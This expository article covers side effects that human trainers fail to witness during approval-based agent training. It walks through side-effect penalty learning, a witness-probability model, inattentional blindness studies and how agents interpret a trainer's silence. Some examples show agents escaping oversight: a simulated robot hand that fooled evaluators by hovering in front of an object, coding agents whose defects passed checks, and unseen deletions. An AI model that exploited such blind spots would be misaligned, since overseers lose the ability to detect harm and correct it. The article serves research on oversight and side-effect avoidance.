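# Side effects the human trainer never witnesses during approval-based training

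## How an agent learns a side-effect penalty from approval and disapproval

In approval-based training, a person approves of some of an artificial agent's actions and disapproves of others, and the agent changes its behaviour to fit. Researchers use it, among other things, to teach agents to avoid side effects, meaning damage that an agent does while carrying out a task whose description doesn't mention that damage. For example, a household robot told to move a box quickly may push it across a rug and dirty the rug. If the designers overlooked the rug, somebody has to supply the missing information after the robot is in use. How well this works depends on what that person knows about the damage, and people who oversee machines miss some of it.

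### Terms

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions taken one after another. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands and whether it is pushing a box. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and a *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state. *Reward* is the number the agent receives for taking an action in a state. Many experiments instead use its negative, *cost*, and measure it in time, with each step adding one unit. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy gives the agent the most reward on average.

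A *side effect* is an undesired change to the environment that the agent's task description does not mention. The *penalty* is how much the agent learns to count an action's side effects against it in a given state. The agent learns this penalty from the approval and disapproval of a person, called the *trainer*.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives a more formal version. A function N(ζ, E) gives the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows a trajectory ζ (a sequence of states and actions) in an environment E. A second function gives the side effect's penalty, which also depends on how much the user is willing to tolerate. The paper's learning method covers only side effects that follow immediately from a single action in a single state, occur every time the agent takes that action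 there, and neither endanger anyone nor stop the agent from finishing its task. This includes dirt on a rug but excludes wear that shows only after twenty crossings, because no single step accounts for the wear.

### A robot with three routes

Suppose a robot has to push a box from one end of a house to the other. It can cross a living-room rug, go over varnished boards in a back hall, or take a tiled passage. Pushing the box over the rug or the boards damages them. This damage counts once per crossing, and one unit of it matters as much as one step.

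| Route | Steps | Damage | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-room rug | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Varnished boards, back hall | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Tiled passage | 14 | 0 | 14 |

An untrained robot counts only steps, so it takes the rug. If the trainer sees everything, the robot learns the right penalty for each floor and takes the tiles, which then score one unit better than the rug.

### Collecting the trainer's judgments

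Most of this discussion builds on a method that appeared in 2020 in a short paper by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, and in a longer conference paper, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*. The 2022 article describes it in full. The agent first collects feedback about side effects, then trains a model that extends this feedback to situations nobody has judged, and finally computes a new policy. The agent starts with no knowledge of its side effects and may have no means of perceiving them, in which case the feedback is its only evidence that the rug is dirty.

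In the approval format, the agent draws state–action pairs at random, without repeats, and asks the trainer about each. An approved action gets a penalty of zero, R_N(s, a) = 0. A disapproved action gets a fixed penalty, R_N(s, a) = k, because disapproval alone doesn't show how bad the damage is. Saisubramanian and colleagues set k to the largest penalty in the problem. They distinguish a strict trainer, who disapproves of every action with a side effect, from a lenient one, who disapproves only of severe damage. The agent cannot tell mild damage from severe under a strict trainer and never learns about mild damage under a lenient one. Neither problem arises in the house with three routes, because both kinds of damage carry a penalty of 10, so with k = 10 a strict trainer's answers reproduce the true penalties exactly.

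In the corrections format, the agent carries out its task while the trainer watches. When the trainer sees an unacceptable action, they stop the agent and name an acceptable one, and the agent records every other action in that state as unacceptable, with penalty k. It records any action the trainer lets pass as acceptable, with penalty zero. A zero in this format may therefore mean only that the trainer didn't interrupt, whereas in the approval format it means the trainer explicitly said "yes". Newer work on corrections, such as *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), also draws information from when the person steps in.

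To answer a question about a sampled pair, the trainer has to know what a heavy box does to varnish but doesn't have to be near the back hall, whereas to correct the robot there, the trainer has to be watching it. Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that corrections take constant oversight and that people may find it hard to judge an isolated action that shows little of the agent's overall behaviour. A later experiment in the same article mixes the two formats. The agent performs a whole run, and the person approves or disapproves of the actions they observe according to whether a side effect occurred. This is arguably closest to how approval would work in a real home, and it requires the trainer to watch, as corrections do.

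Random sampling also spreads the questions over the whole environment, while corrections come only from states the agent passes through on its usual route. The 2022 article treats this limit as a sampling bias.

### From judgments to a new policy

No trainer can judge every action in every state, so the agent has to generalise. The 2022 article uses a random forest for this, which averages the predictions of a set of decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the data. The forest predicts a penalty from a few features of the state. In the box-pushing test, these are whether the agent is pushing the box and what type of surface is beneath it. Because location is not a feature, a few disapprovals on one stretch of rug raise the predicted penalty on every other stretch.

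This method works only if the agent's features include whatever the damage depends on. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed surface type from the features, the agent was worse at avoiding side effects. It could record only that it was pushing a box, which the trainer approved of in one place and disapproved of in another.

The last step is replanning. The article ranks the two objectives, with the task first and the side effects second, and allows a limited loss on the task. The name for this permitted loss is *slack*, written δ. The agent works out the best it could do on the task alone, keeps the options that fall short of this by no more than the slack, and picks the one with the lowest predicted penalty. In the formal version, an action a remains available in state s if

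max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ,

where the maximum runs over the available actions a′, Q₁ is the expected task reward from taking an action and then continuing, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

An accompanying algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. It solves the task once normally and once with every damaging action disabled, then subtracts to get the slack. Ignoring discounting, the robot in the house needs a slack of 14 − 5 = 9 steps. With a slack of 8, it can't take the route over the tiles and must cross either the rug or the boards, which carry equal penalties. The method breaks ties in favour of the task, so the robot crosses the rug, even though its trainer has disapproved of this and it has learned the penalty correctly. If every route causes damage, as when a rug covers the entire floor, the algorithm returns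 an infinite slack and the user has to choose a value.

### Box-pushing and driving experiments

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in two simulated 15-by-15 grid worlds, with five test layouts each. In the first, an agent pushes a box to a goal as fast as it can. Pushing the box over one type of surface causes severe damage (a penalty of 10), and pushing it over another causes mild damage (a penalty of 5). In the second, a car drives to a destination, and each move has a cost of 2 at low speed or 1 at high speed. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, with a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise.

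With about 500 samples, strict approval substantially reduced the average penalty where the task could be done without damage, as did a format that gives the agent the exact penalty for each sampled pair. Lenient approval did worse because it did not penalize mild damage. Corrections needed fewer samples than any of these because each one also supplies an acceptable alternative. Strict approval did less well when the researchers built box-pushing layouts in which some damage was unavoidable and set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost. The agent then had to choose the lesser damage, but it could not tell which was lesser because every disapproval carried the same penalty, k.

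The figure of 500 partly reflects how simple these worlds are. The box-pushing model has two features and the driving model has three (speed, puddle, pedestrian), so the forest has to distinguish fewer than ten kinds of situation. A furnished house would have many more. The experiments do show that an agent can learn a penalty from correct judgments and use it to choose a policy that reduces side effects, and that task performance can suffer little as a result. As the researchers raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the computed minimum, the side-effect penalty tended to fall while the average task cost barely changed.

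### A weighted sum and a safe starting point

Later work from Saisubramanian's group replaces the ranking with a sum. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, have the robot optimise

R(s, a) = θ₁R_T(s, a) + θ₂R̂_N(s, a),

where R_T is the task reward, R̂_N is the learned penalty (a negative number when the other term is a reward), and the two weights set their relative importance. Both weights equal 1 in the experiments, and no damage, mild damage and severe damage cost 0, 5 and 10. This is the arithmetic of the three-route table. With correct penalties the totals come to 15, 18 and 14, and the robot takes the tiles without anyone having to choose a slack.

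The 2022 article argued for ranking objectives partly because time and cleaning costs come in different units, which makes weights hard to set. A weighted sum can also lead an agent to accept damage in exchange for speed. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives the example of an agent that cuts through an unsafe region because the shorter path outweighs the penalty. A ranking that puts safety first makes the agent go around. The ranking of Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein does not offer this protection because it puts the task first. Explicit penalties are still used with newer systems. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that grant one another favours. Among favours designed as traps, a penalty on harm to an absent team cut such harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% with the penalty compared with 77.5% without it.

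Anand and Saisubramanian's main novelty is how the robot asks for feedback. It groups states by their features and asks more about groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It chooses between approval, corrections and other formats based on how informative each has been, how much effort it takes the person and how likely the person is to reply. Approval alone needed more samples than corrections, but combining the two helped considerably.

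The paper's algorithm starts by labeling every action in every state as safe, both in the data it learns from and in the model's predictions. This assumption matters a good deal for damage that nobody reports. If the robot asks and the person does not reply, the algorithm makes no update. An action that never draws an answer therefore keeps its safe label in the data, and the classifier trains on that label as though a person had supplied it. An earlier workshop paper, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), states that the agent assumes its actions are harmless unless feedback indicates otherwise.

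In the final version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026) still start the model's predictions at "safe" everywhere, but they now fill the initial data with labels drawn at random from the three categories. In their worked example, however, unqueried actions have the label for no damage.

All three versions keep the second assumption, that human feedback is "immediate and accurate, when available". The workshop paper criticises earlier methods for assuming that a user will always respond, when in practice people are busy or away. Anand and Saisubramanian therefore give each format a probability of receiving a reply. That probability is the same at all times and in all states, so a trainer in their model is as likely to answer about the back hall as about the living room.

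### Who supplies the answers in the experiments

In the simulations, a program with access to the true penalties stood in for the human trainer. Saisubramanian and colleagues call it an "oracle" in their 2020 short paper. A strict simulated trainer disapproves of every action with a side effect, wherever in the grid it happens, because the program looks up the penalty. In the later papers, the simulated trainer selects at random from actions that are in fact safe and acceptable, favouring the better ones. It can therefore recommend a clumsy route but never a damaging one. Anand and Saisubramanian state that the human knows the true pattern of side effects and the agent does not.

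Anand and colleagues later tested their method with 30 people and a physical robot arm, which delivered a plush toy and a rigid box across a table of obstacles. For approval, participants watched a single simulated action and clicked "yes" or "no", and they rated this the least laborious of the four feedback formats. The average penalty was 3.83 when the robot chose both its questions and their format, compared with 10.50 when it could ask only for demonstrations. However, the participants were judging collisions in plain view on a small grid, and the researchers had decided beforehand which ones counted as mild or severe.

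The 2022 article acknowledges at the end that people are slow to respond and may give inaccurate feedback, and Anand and colleagues list biased feedback as an open challenge. In the example of the robot in the house, a simulated trainer disapproves of side effects on the varnished boards as reliably as those on the rug, but a person sitting in the living room can't see the boards.

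## Ways a trainer can fail to witness a side effect

The wall between the living room and the back hall is one reason a trainer may not know that the robot has damaged the boards. The trainer may also be out of the house, look at the boards while distracted, or mistake a scratch for a reflection. In each case, they have no reason to disapprove. The cause still matters, because a camera in the hall would help a trainer who can't see the boards but not one who misjudges what they see.

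### Witnessing and its probability

A trainer *witnesses* a side effect if they perceive it and recognise it as damage in time to react, that is, while their approval or disapproval could still count for the action that caused it. They don't have to see it. The sound of breaking glass will do, as will a line in a program's log. The *witness probability*, w, is the chance that this happens for a given kind of side effect k:

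w(k) = P(the trainer perceives the effect and recognises it as damage in time | an effect of kind k occurs).

Four things have to go right, so w is a product of four factors, each conditional on the ones before it:

w = P(present) × P(in view) × P(noticed) × P(recognised).

"Present" means the trainer is overseeing the agent at the time, and "in view" means some trace of the effect reaches their senses or screen.

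Suppose the trainer in the house with three routes is at home for 90% of the robot's crossings and always sits facing the rug, where dirt is obvious. Then w is 0.9 for the rug. If they can see into the back hall for a quarter of that time, notice four in five of the scratches that happen in view, and recognise half of those as damage, w for the boards there is 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.09. The two kinds of damage are equally bad, but crossing the rug is ten times as likely to draw disapproval as crossing the boards, so the robot learns a larger penalty for the rug.

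Existing methods mostly leave out w. Saisubramanian and colleagues define the side effects they study as those "observed immediately after an action execution", and they expect users to be able to estimate the chance of damage by watching the agent's actions and their consequences. The reply probability in Anand and Saisubramanian's model differs from w because it does not vary from room to room, as w can.

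### Four points of failure

Each factor in the product can fail separately.

| Failure | In the house | With a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer absent | The trainer is at work when the robot pushes the box over the rug. | A coding agent runs overnight and overwrites a colleague's settings. |
| Effect out of view | The trainer is in the living room when the robot scratches the boards in the back hall. | The log lists the files the agent edited but not the database records it deleted. |
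| In view but unnoticed | The trainer is watching whether the box will fit through a doorway and misses the scratch appearing beneath it. | The log records the deletion on one line among several hundred, and the trainer scrolls past it. |
| Noticed but not recognised | The trainer sees a pale line on the varnish and takes it for a reflection. | The trainer reads that the agent removed an "old" folder and assumes it was tidying up, but the folder held the only copy of someone's work. |

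All four failures can occur when the trainer judges a run as it happens, but not when the trainer answers questions about sampled state–action pairs, because answering them doesn't require the trainer to witness anything.

### Telling unwitnessed damage from leniency and slow reactions

A disapproval may also be missing or misplaced for reasons unrelated to witnessing. A lenient trainer knows about the damage and tolerates it. A slow trainer knows about it but objects only after the agent has moved on, so the disapproval counts against some later action. To tell these cases apart, one can ask whether the same trainer would now disapprove if shown a complete recording with the damage pointed out.

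A trainer who is told about the damage and does not disapprove is lenient. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from a study of people supervising a web-browsing agent, in which one participant noticed an error and thought it was acceptable. If the trainer disapproves and the damage is news to them, they had not witnessed it. If they disapprove but knew at the time, they witnessed it and the problem lies in their reaction.

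The recording has to be complete because film shot from the trainer's armchair would leave out the back hall. Someone has to point out the damage because a person can overlook the same thing twice. The viewer has to be the same trainer because people differ in what they tolerate. The test also assumes that the trainer's standards stay the same, but they may change. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants often changed their idea of a correct result as the agent worked, and a trainer may object more to a scratch that someone just pointed out than to one they found themselves.

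A trainer might hear a crash in the kitchen from another room. If they can tell from the sound that the robot has broken something, they have witnessed the damage without seeing it. If they think a book fell or the cat caused the crash, they have noticed the effect without recognising it as damage by the robot, and they would learn what happened from a recording. If they know what happened but walk to the kitchen before objecting, they have witnessed the damage but reacted slowly.

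A scratch that the trainer finds a week later still counts as an unwitnessed side effect, even though the trainer recognizes it as damage. The robot may have crossed the floorboards thirty times since making the scratch, so the trainer can no longer direct disapproval at the crossing that caused it. A recording would show which crossing that was. The discovery is still useful, but the trainer needs some other way to report it.

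People who are present but not watching are harder to classify. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. One could call this person absent or inattentive, but any damage they miss is unwitnessed either way. Another interviewee checked the system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing well. If trainers behave like this, w falls as the agent improves, and a value measured in the first week of training will be too high by the tenth week.

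### When the agent cannot represent the cause

The agent can also miss a side effect when its features leave out what the damage depends on, such as the type of floor. There are four cases, depending on whether the trainer witnesses the damage and whether the agent's features include those factors.

| | The agent's features include the cause | The agent's features omit the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **The trainer witnesses the damage** | The agent can learn the penalty (the rug, with floor type as a feature). | The trainer's judgments look contradictory to the agent (the rug, without floor type). |
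| **The trainer does not witness the damage** | The agent could learn the penalty, but nobody supplies it (the back hall, with floor type). | The agent has neither the feedback nor the means to use it (the back hall, without floor type). |

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the top right-hand case, the opposite of the trainer's problem, by removing surface type from the box-pushing agent's features while their simulated trainer still knew about all the damage. They did the same in the driving world by removing puddles and pedestrians, which left only the car's speed. The agents learned less well in both worlds, whether they relied on human feedback or explored by themselves.

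A model that minimises squared error predicts the average penalty for each kind of situation it can distinguish. Suppose it can't tell surfaces apart. If a fifth of the sampled pushes happen on a damaging surface and each of those has a penalty of 10, the model predicts a penalty of 2 for every push. In the house, this would make the tiled passage look worst, because it takes the most pushing, so the robot would go over the rug. The driving agent does a little better, since it can learn that high speed is risky. It could avoid all splashing by driving slowly everywhere, but the slack may only be enough for slowing down at puddles.

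Missing features produce conflicting judgments in the data. If the trainer never sees the back hall, there is no such conflict and the data look clean. At intermediate values of w, the trainer catches some scratches and misses others, which also produces conflicting judgments. A designer who sees the conflict might add features when the real problem is that the trainer can't see every scratch.

### Missing what is in plain view

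People can look at something and fail to notice it because their attention is on a different task. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*. In the best-known experiment, Simons and Chabris (*Gorillas in our midst*, 1999) showed 192 observers a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black. Each observer counted the passes of one team. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit took five seconds to walk through the players. The researchers then asked each observer whether they had noticed anything unusual, and followed up with increasingly specific questions.

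Overall, 46% of observers missed the event. Some videos superimposed separate films, which made the figures look transparent and the event harder to see, but a third of observers missed it even in ordinary footage. When observers had the harder task of counting bounce passes and aerial passes separately, the share who noticed fell from 64% to 45%. The black gorilla was noticed by 58% of observers who followed the black team and 27% of those who followed the white team. In an extra test with 12 people, the gorilla stopped in the middle and thumped its chest, and half still missed it.

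These findings are a problem for approval-based training because a trainer usually has a task too, which is to judge whether the robot is doing its job. Side effects are by definition outside that job. A trainer checking how fast the box moves is in much the same position as an observer counting passes, and the more closely they check, the less attention they have left for the floor.

Expertise doesn't prevent a trainer from missing a side effect in plain view. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans. The last case contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists did not report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. A record of where a trainer looked is therefore weak evidence that they witnessed what was there.

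Recent work disputes whether people in these experiments see nothing at all. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran five experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared off to one side, and 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the researchers told this group about the line and made them choose which side it had been on, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even people who were highly confident they had seen nothing did better than chance as a group.

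Part of the explanation is that people are reluctant to say yes. In the last experiment, an unexpected shape crossed the screen for five seconds. Among those who saw a display with the shape, 71% reported something, as did about 7% of those who saw a display without it. Signal detection theory, a standard way of separating what people can perceive from how willing they are to report it, uses these two rates, H (hits) and F (false alarms):

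sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and bias c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Here z(H) is about 0.55 and z(F) about −1.45, so d′ is 2.0 and c is 0.45. A positive c means that people lean towards "no" whether or not anything was there.

A trainer may therefore have a faint impression of damage and not mention it. Under the recording test, they would count as not having witnessed the damage, and the agent would receive no disapproval, even though the trainer had some information about it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) point out in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* that the remedy depends on where the failure occurs. Different instructions or incentives can make an underconfident observer speak up, but a perceptual failure requires changing what the person is looking at.

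The amount of hidden knowledge is modest, though. If some of the 28.6% knew the side and the rest guessed, a score of 63.6% would mean that only about 27% of them knew. Nartker and colleagues prefer to treat awareness as a matter of degree. The results also describe groups, so they can't establish what any one person saw. With moving displays, people who denied noticing the shape could guess its colour and form better than chance, but not which side it was on. A trainer would need to know at least the location of damage to connect it with an action.

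### From laboratory displays to robots and logs

The percentages from these experiments are not estimates of w, because each participant provides only one trial, after which the object is no longer unexpected, while a trainer who found dirt on the rug yesterday will look for it today. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) reviewed 14 papers on doctors, nurses and students who missed things in scans, operations and simulated emergencies. The misses were common, but most of the studies could not establish inattentional blindness as the cause. Medical staff generally know that other problems may turn up, so many of their misses may come from dividing their attention between several targets.

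People notice much more when they know what to look for. Hults and colleagues cite a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions, in which routine readings missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. By analogy, w should be higher for kinds of damage that the trainer already has in mind. The laboratory results are a better guide to damage that nobody has thought of, which is the kind designers most need a trainer to catch.

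Whether a trainer notices a side effect also depends on the kind of damage. In another study from the review, 73 surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation. Among those counting instrument movements, 8% noticed a stray swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 47% of those who only watched. About 90% of both groups noticed a suture in the centre. A single figure for how observant a trainer is would hide this difference, so w is defined for each kind of side effect.

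The trainer of a software agent often reads a log instead of watching the agent act. The nearest medical parallel is an experiment in *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), in which 90 physicians were given four written radiology reports and three minutes for each. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. When it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, 75% of the physicians marked it, compared with 21.7% when it was a normal eye examination in a report on something else. Some may have noticed the sentence without mentioning it, so the true rates could be higher. Even so, the gap suggests that an out-of-place entry is easy to miss when it is worded like the entries around it, as a harmful command in a log usually is.

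Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied 12 people overseeing Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that carries out tasks in a web browser and displays its steps. In one attempt at ordering a pizza, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart held only two. The researchers later built a clearer interface and tested it with 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. They were also more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A better display can evidently save time without raising w by much.

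Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed, despite feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

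All these participants were checking the agent's task, and the errors were in that task. People probably miss side effects more often, since someone checking whether a program works has little reason to ask what else the agent changed, but these experiments did not test that. Asking users about their experience won't settle the question either. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a given failure rated it as more noticeable than did people who only thought it plausible. But people can report a failure only if they noticed it, so the first group leaves out everyone who experienced the failure without noticing.

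### Misreading what is in view

Attentive people can draw the wrong conclusion from what they see, as a well-known case from 2017 shows. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better. A program then fitted a reward function to the answers and used it to train the agent. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

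OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post by Amodei, Christiano and Ray about the same work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand in front of it, which looked like a successful grasp on camera. The evaluators were present and watching the hand they had to judge. But a single camera image conveys little depth, so from that angle they could not easily tell a hand in front of the object from a hand around it. This is an example of *partial observability*, in which someone's observations are not enough to determine the state of the environment.

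The robot failed at its task and did no damage, so this was not a side effect. Evaluators also approved of the pose, and training reinforced it, whereas unwitnessed damage usually gets no response. But the evaluators made the same mistake in perception as a trainer who takes a scratch for a reflection. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy for evaluators to judge. The researchers could make this fix only because they already knew that the evaluators were misjudging depth.

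## Whether a trainer's silence counts as approval

The people who misjudged the position of OpenAI's robot hand still gave an answer, but a trainer who doesn't see a scratch in the back hall usually says nothing. The agent then has to decide how to interpret the lack of a response. A *signal* is a trainer's explicit approval or disapproval, and *silence* is the absence of any signal after an action. Under the corrections rule, the agent records silence as acceptance, with a penalty of zero.

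### The steps from silence to approval

Suppose the robot pushes the box over the varnished boards and the trainer stays silent. The robot can conclude that it did no damage the trainer minds only if four things are true:

1. The trainer was watching.
2. They would have perceived any damage.
3. They would have recognised it as damage.
4. They would have disapproved in time.

A trainer may stay silent about a side effect without approving of it. They may have been absent, or the damage may have been out of their view. They may also have overlooked the damage or misread it. Even a trainer who saw and understood it may have given no negative feedback because they are lenient or slow to react.

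If all four premises hold, the trainer would have disapproved of any damage, so silence means there was none. But the robot usually can't check the premises, and all four can hold for the rug without holding for the boards a few metres away.

How often a trainer stays silent about damage depends on how likely they are to witness it. With the earlier witness probabilities of 0.09 for the boards and 0.9 for the rug, even a trainer who objects to all the damage they witness would stay silent after 91% of the crossings that scratch the boards and 10% of those that dirty the rug.

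### Explicit approval given in ignorance

Asking trainers to speak up does not remove the problem. Suppose the robot scratches the floorboards while carrying the box to the far end of the house. The trainer doesn't see this happen, but hears the box arrive, sees that it is intact and says "good". The robot now has explicit approval for a run that caused damage. The trainer approved of the delivery, but the robot can't tell from its data whether the approval also covered the route.

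When the trainer gives an explicit "good", the robot no longer has to assume that the trainer would have reacted. It still has to assume that the trainer was watching the floor, noticed any scratch and recognized it as damage. Wrongly taking "good" as approval of a scratch may also do more harm than misreading silence, because learning methods tend to give explicit signals more weight.

### Four readings of silence

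The case for reading silence as approval is that people don't praise a robot for every harmless thing it does. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier research in which people stopped rewarding an agent once it appeared to have learned its task. An agent that ignored silence would discard much of the evidence that it was doing well. If the agent is reasonably competent, most of its actions are harmless, so reading silence as approval is usually right.

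Other methods treat silence as no information. In policy shaping, the method that Cederborg and colleagues tested, the agent estimates the chance that an action is good as

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ),

where Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals and C is the assumed chance that any one judgment is right. With C = 0.7, one approval gives 0.7 and one disapproval gives 0.3. Silence leaves Δ at zero and the estimate at 0.5. A trainer who has left the house cannot mislead this agent, although it learns nothing from a trainer who is watching closely and has no complaint.

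Silence can also be mild disapproval. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, give the example of dog trainers who hand out many treats and rarely punish. A dog that expects a treat and doesn't get one can infer that it did something wrong. Some learning methods have a similar effect by accident. If approval counts as 1, silence counts as 0 and the agent averages the two, an action that drew one approval and then nine silences gets a value of 0.1, even if the trainer went quiet because the agent had got it right.

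Loftin and colleagues conclude that no single reading of silence is correct for every trainer. Its meaning depends on when a particular trainer tends to give feedback, which an agent can try to learn.

### Learning a trainer's habits

In their model, the trainer first judges whether the agent's action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. They then respond or stay silent. The probability of silence is μ⁺ if they judged the action correct and μ⁻ if they judged it incorrect, so that

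P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

The agent keeps a probability for each action that might be the correct one in a given situation. After each response, including silence, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

new P(a is correct) ∝ P(response | a is correct) × old P(a is correct).

It then rescales the results to add up to 1. Loftin and colleagues call this strategy-aware Bayesian learning, or SABL.

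Suppose the robot has to choose between the boards and the tiles and initially gives each a 50% chance of being correct. It takes the boards, and the trainer stays silent. With ε = 0.05, the update depends on the trainer's habits as follows.

| Trainer's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Chance of silence if the boards are correct | Chance of silence if they are incorrect | Updated chance that the boards are correct |
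|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Mainly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 14% |
| Mainly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 86% |

The same silence can be evidence for the boards, evidence against them or no evidence at all, depending on the trainer's habits. If the trainer mainly punishes, three silences in a row would raise the boards' probability from 50% to 99.6%. A single explicit approval would raise it from 50% to 95% whatever the trainer's habits, so a "good" from a trainer who hasn't seen the side effects can do a lot of damage.

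An agent that assumes the wrong habit gets the meaning of silence backwards, and Loftin and colleagues warn that this can severely degrade learning. They therefore built a second version, I-SABL, that infers the habit. It relies on situations where explicit signals have already shown which action is right, and considers how often the trainer stayed silent there after right and wrong actions. After some algebra, the method comes down to choosing, in each situation, the action with the highest score

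α(n₊ − n₋) + βn₀,

where n₊, n₋ and n₀ count the approvals, disapprovals and silences that the action has drawn. The weight β is positive if the trainer seems to keep quiet mainly after correct actions and negative if they seem to keep quiet mainly after mistakes.

Volunteers tested both versions by training a cartoon dog to chase away rats. In the first study, SABL was set to ignore silence and learned the complete behaviour in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that treated feedback as numerical reward. In the second study, I-SABL needed significantly fewer steps than SABL to learn the complete behaviour, so the trainers' silences evidently held useful information.

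These volunteers could see the dog and the rat at all times. A trainer sitting in the living room might object whenever the robot dirties the rug, but be unable to see it cross the boards. I-SABL correctly infers that this person punishes errors, so β is positive. But it uses the same β for the whole house, so every silent crossing adds to the boards' score. If the trainer objects more reliably to the errors they see, the robot treats their silence about unseen ones as stronger evidence of approval.

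The error rate ε does not correct for this. Loftin and colleagues could estimate it only from explicit feedback, because they couldn't tell from a silence whether the trainer had made a mistake. Their estimates, 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 for one group of paid online workers, therefore exclude any damage the trainer didn't comment on. The model also applies the same ε to every action, but a trainer behind a wall misses the scratch every time.

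One can add the witness probability, w, to the model by assuming that a trainer who misses damage responds as they would to a harmless crossing. With w = 0.09, the trainer who mainly punishes stays silent after a damaging crossing with probability 0.09 × 0.14 + 0.91 × 0.86, or about 0.80, compared with 0.86 after a harmless one. A single silence should then raise the probability that crossing the boards is harmless from 50% to 52%, rather than to the 86% calculated without w.

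Few people in these studies mainly punished. Volunteers did so in 6 of their 227 training sessions, mainly rewarded in 125, and did both in 93. Many volunteers came from dog-training groups, but mainly punishing was just as rare among the online workers, most of whom did both. But side effects probably encourage a different habit, because people have little reason to praise a robot for leaving a floor alone, and the corrections format gives them no way to do so. Habits can also change during training, which the model doesn't allow for. In the first study, trainers moved from mainly rewarding to doing both in 6.9% of sessions.

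If the trainer mainly gives rewards, the robot would make the opposite error. It would treat the trainer's silence about the back hall as evidence against every crossing there, including harmless ones, so it would lose some time but avoid damaging the varnish.

### What Pac-Man's teachers meant by silence

Cederborg and colleagues compared ways of interpreting a trainer's silence. They showed 26 volunteers videos of Pac-Man, a game in which a character collects food in a maze while avoiding a ghost. The volunteers pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one, and on average they stayed silent about 30% of the time.

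All 26 people first judged two videos with no instructions about silence. The researchers then told 13 of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and told the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged mirror images of the same two videos, so the actions were the same but looked new. To measure the quality of each person's judgments, the researchers had a learning program play 1,000 games with their help and took its average score.

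Telling people that silence meant "good" made their judgments less useful. On one board, the program averaged 354 points with no teacher, 413 with judgments from people given the open-ended instructions, 410 with judgments from people who were told that silence meant "bad", and 371 with judgments from people who were told that it meant "good". The ranking was the same on the second board, but the gaps were smaller.

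The researchers then varied how the program interpreted silence. With the open-ended judgments, it learned best when it treated silence as "good". This interpretation worked better even for people who had just heard that their silence would count as "bad".

This is direct experimental support for reading silence as approval, but Cederborg and colleagues point out a weakness. The videos showed games the experimenters had played themselves, so the actions were better than random. The program also did better with a data set that labelled every action "good" than with one that labelled them all "bad". Reading silence as approval may therefore have helped because most of the actions were sensible, whatever people meant by not pressing a key.

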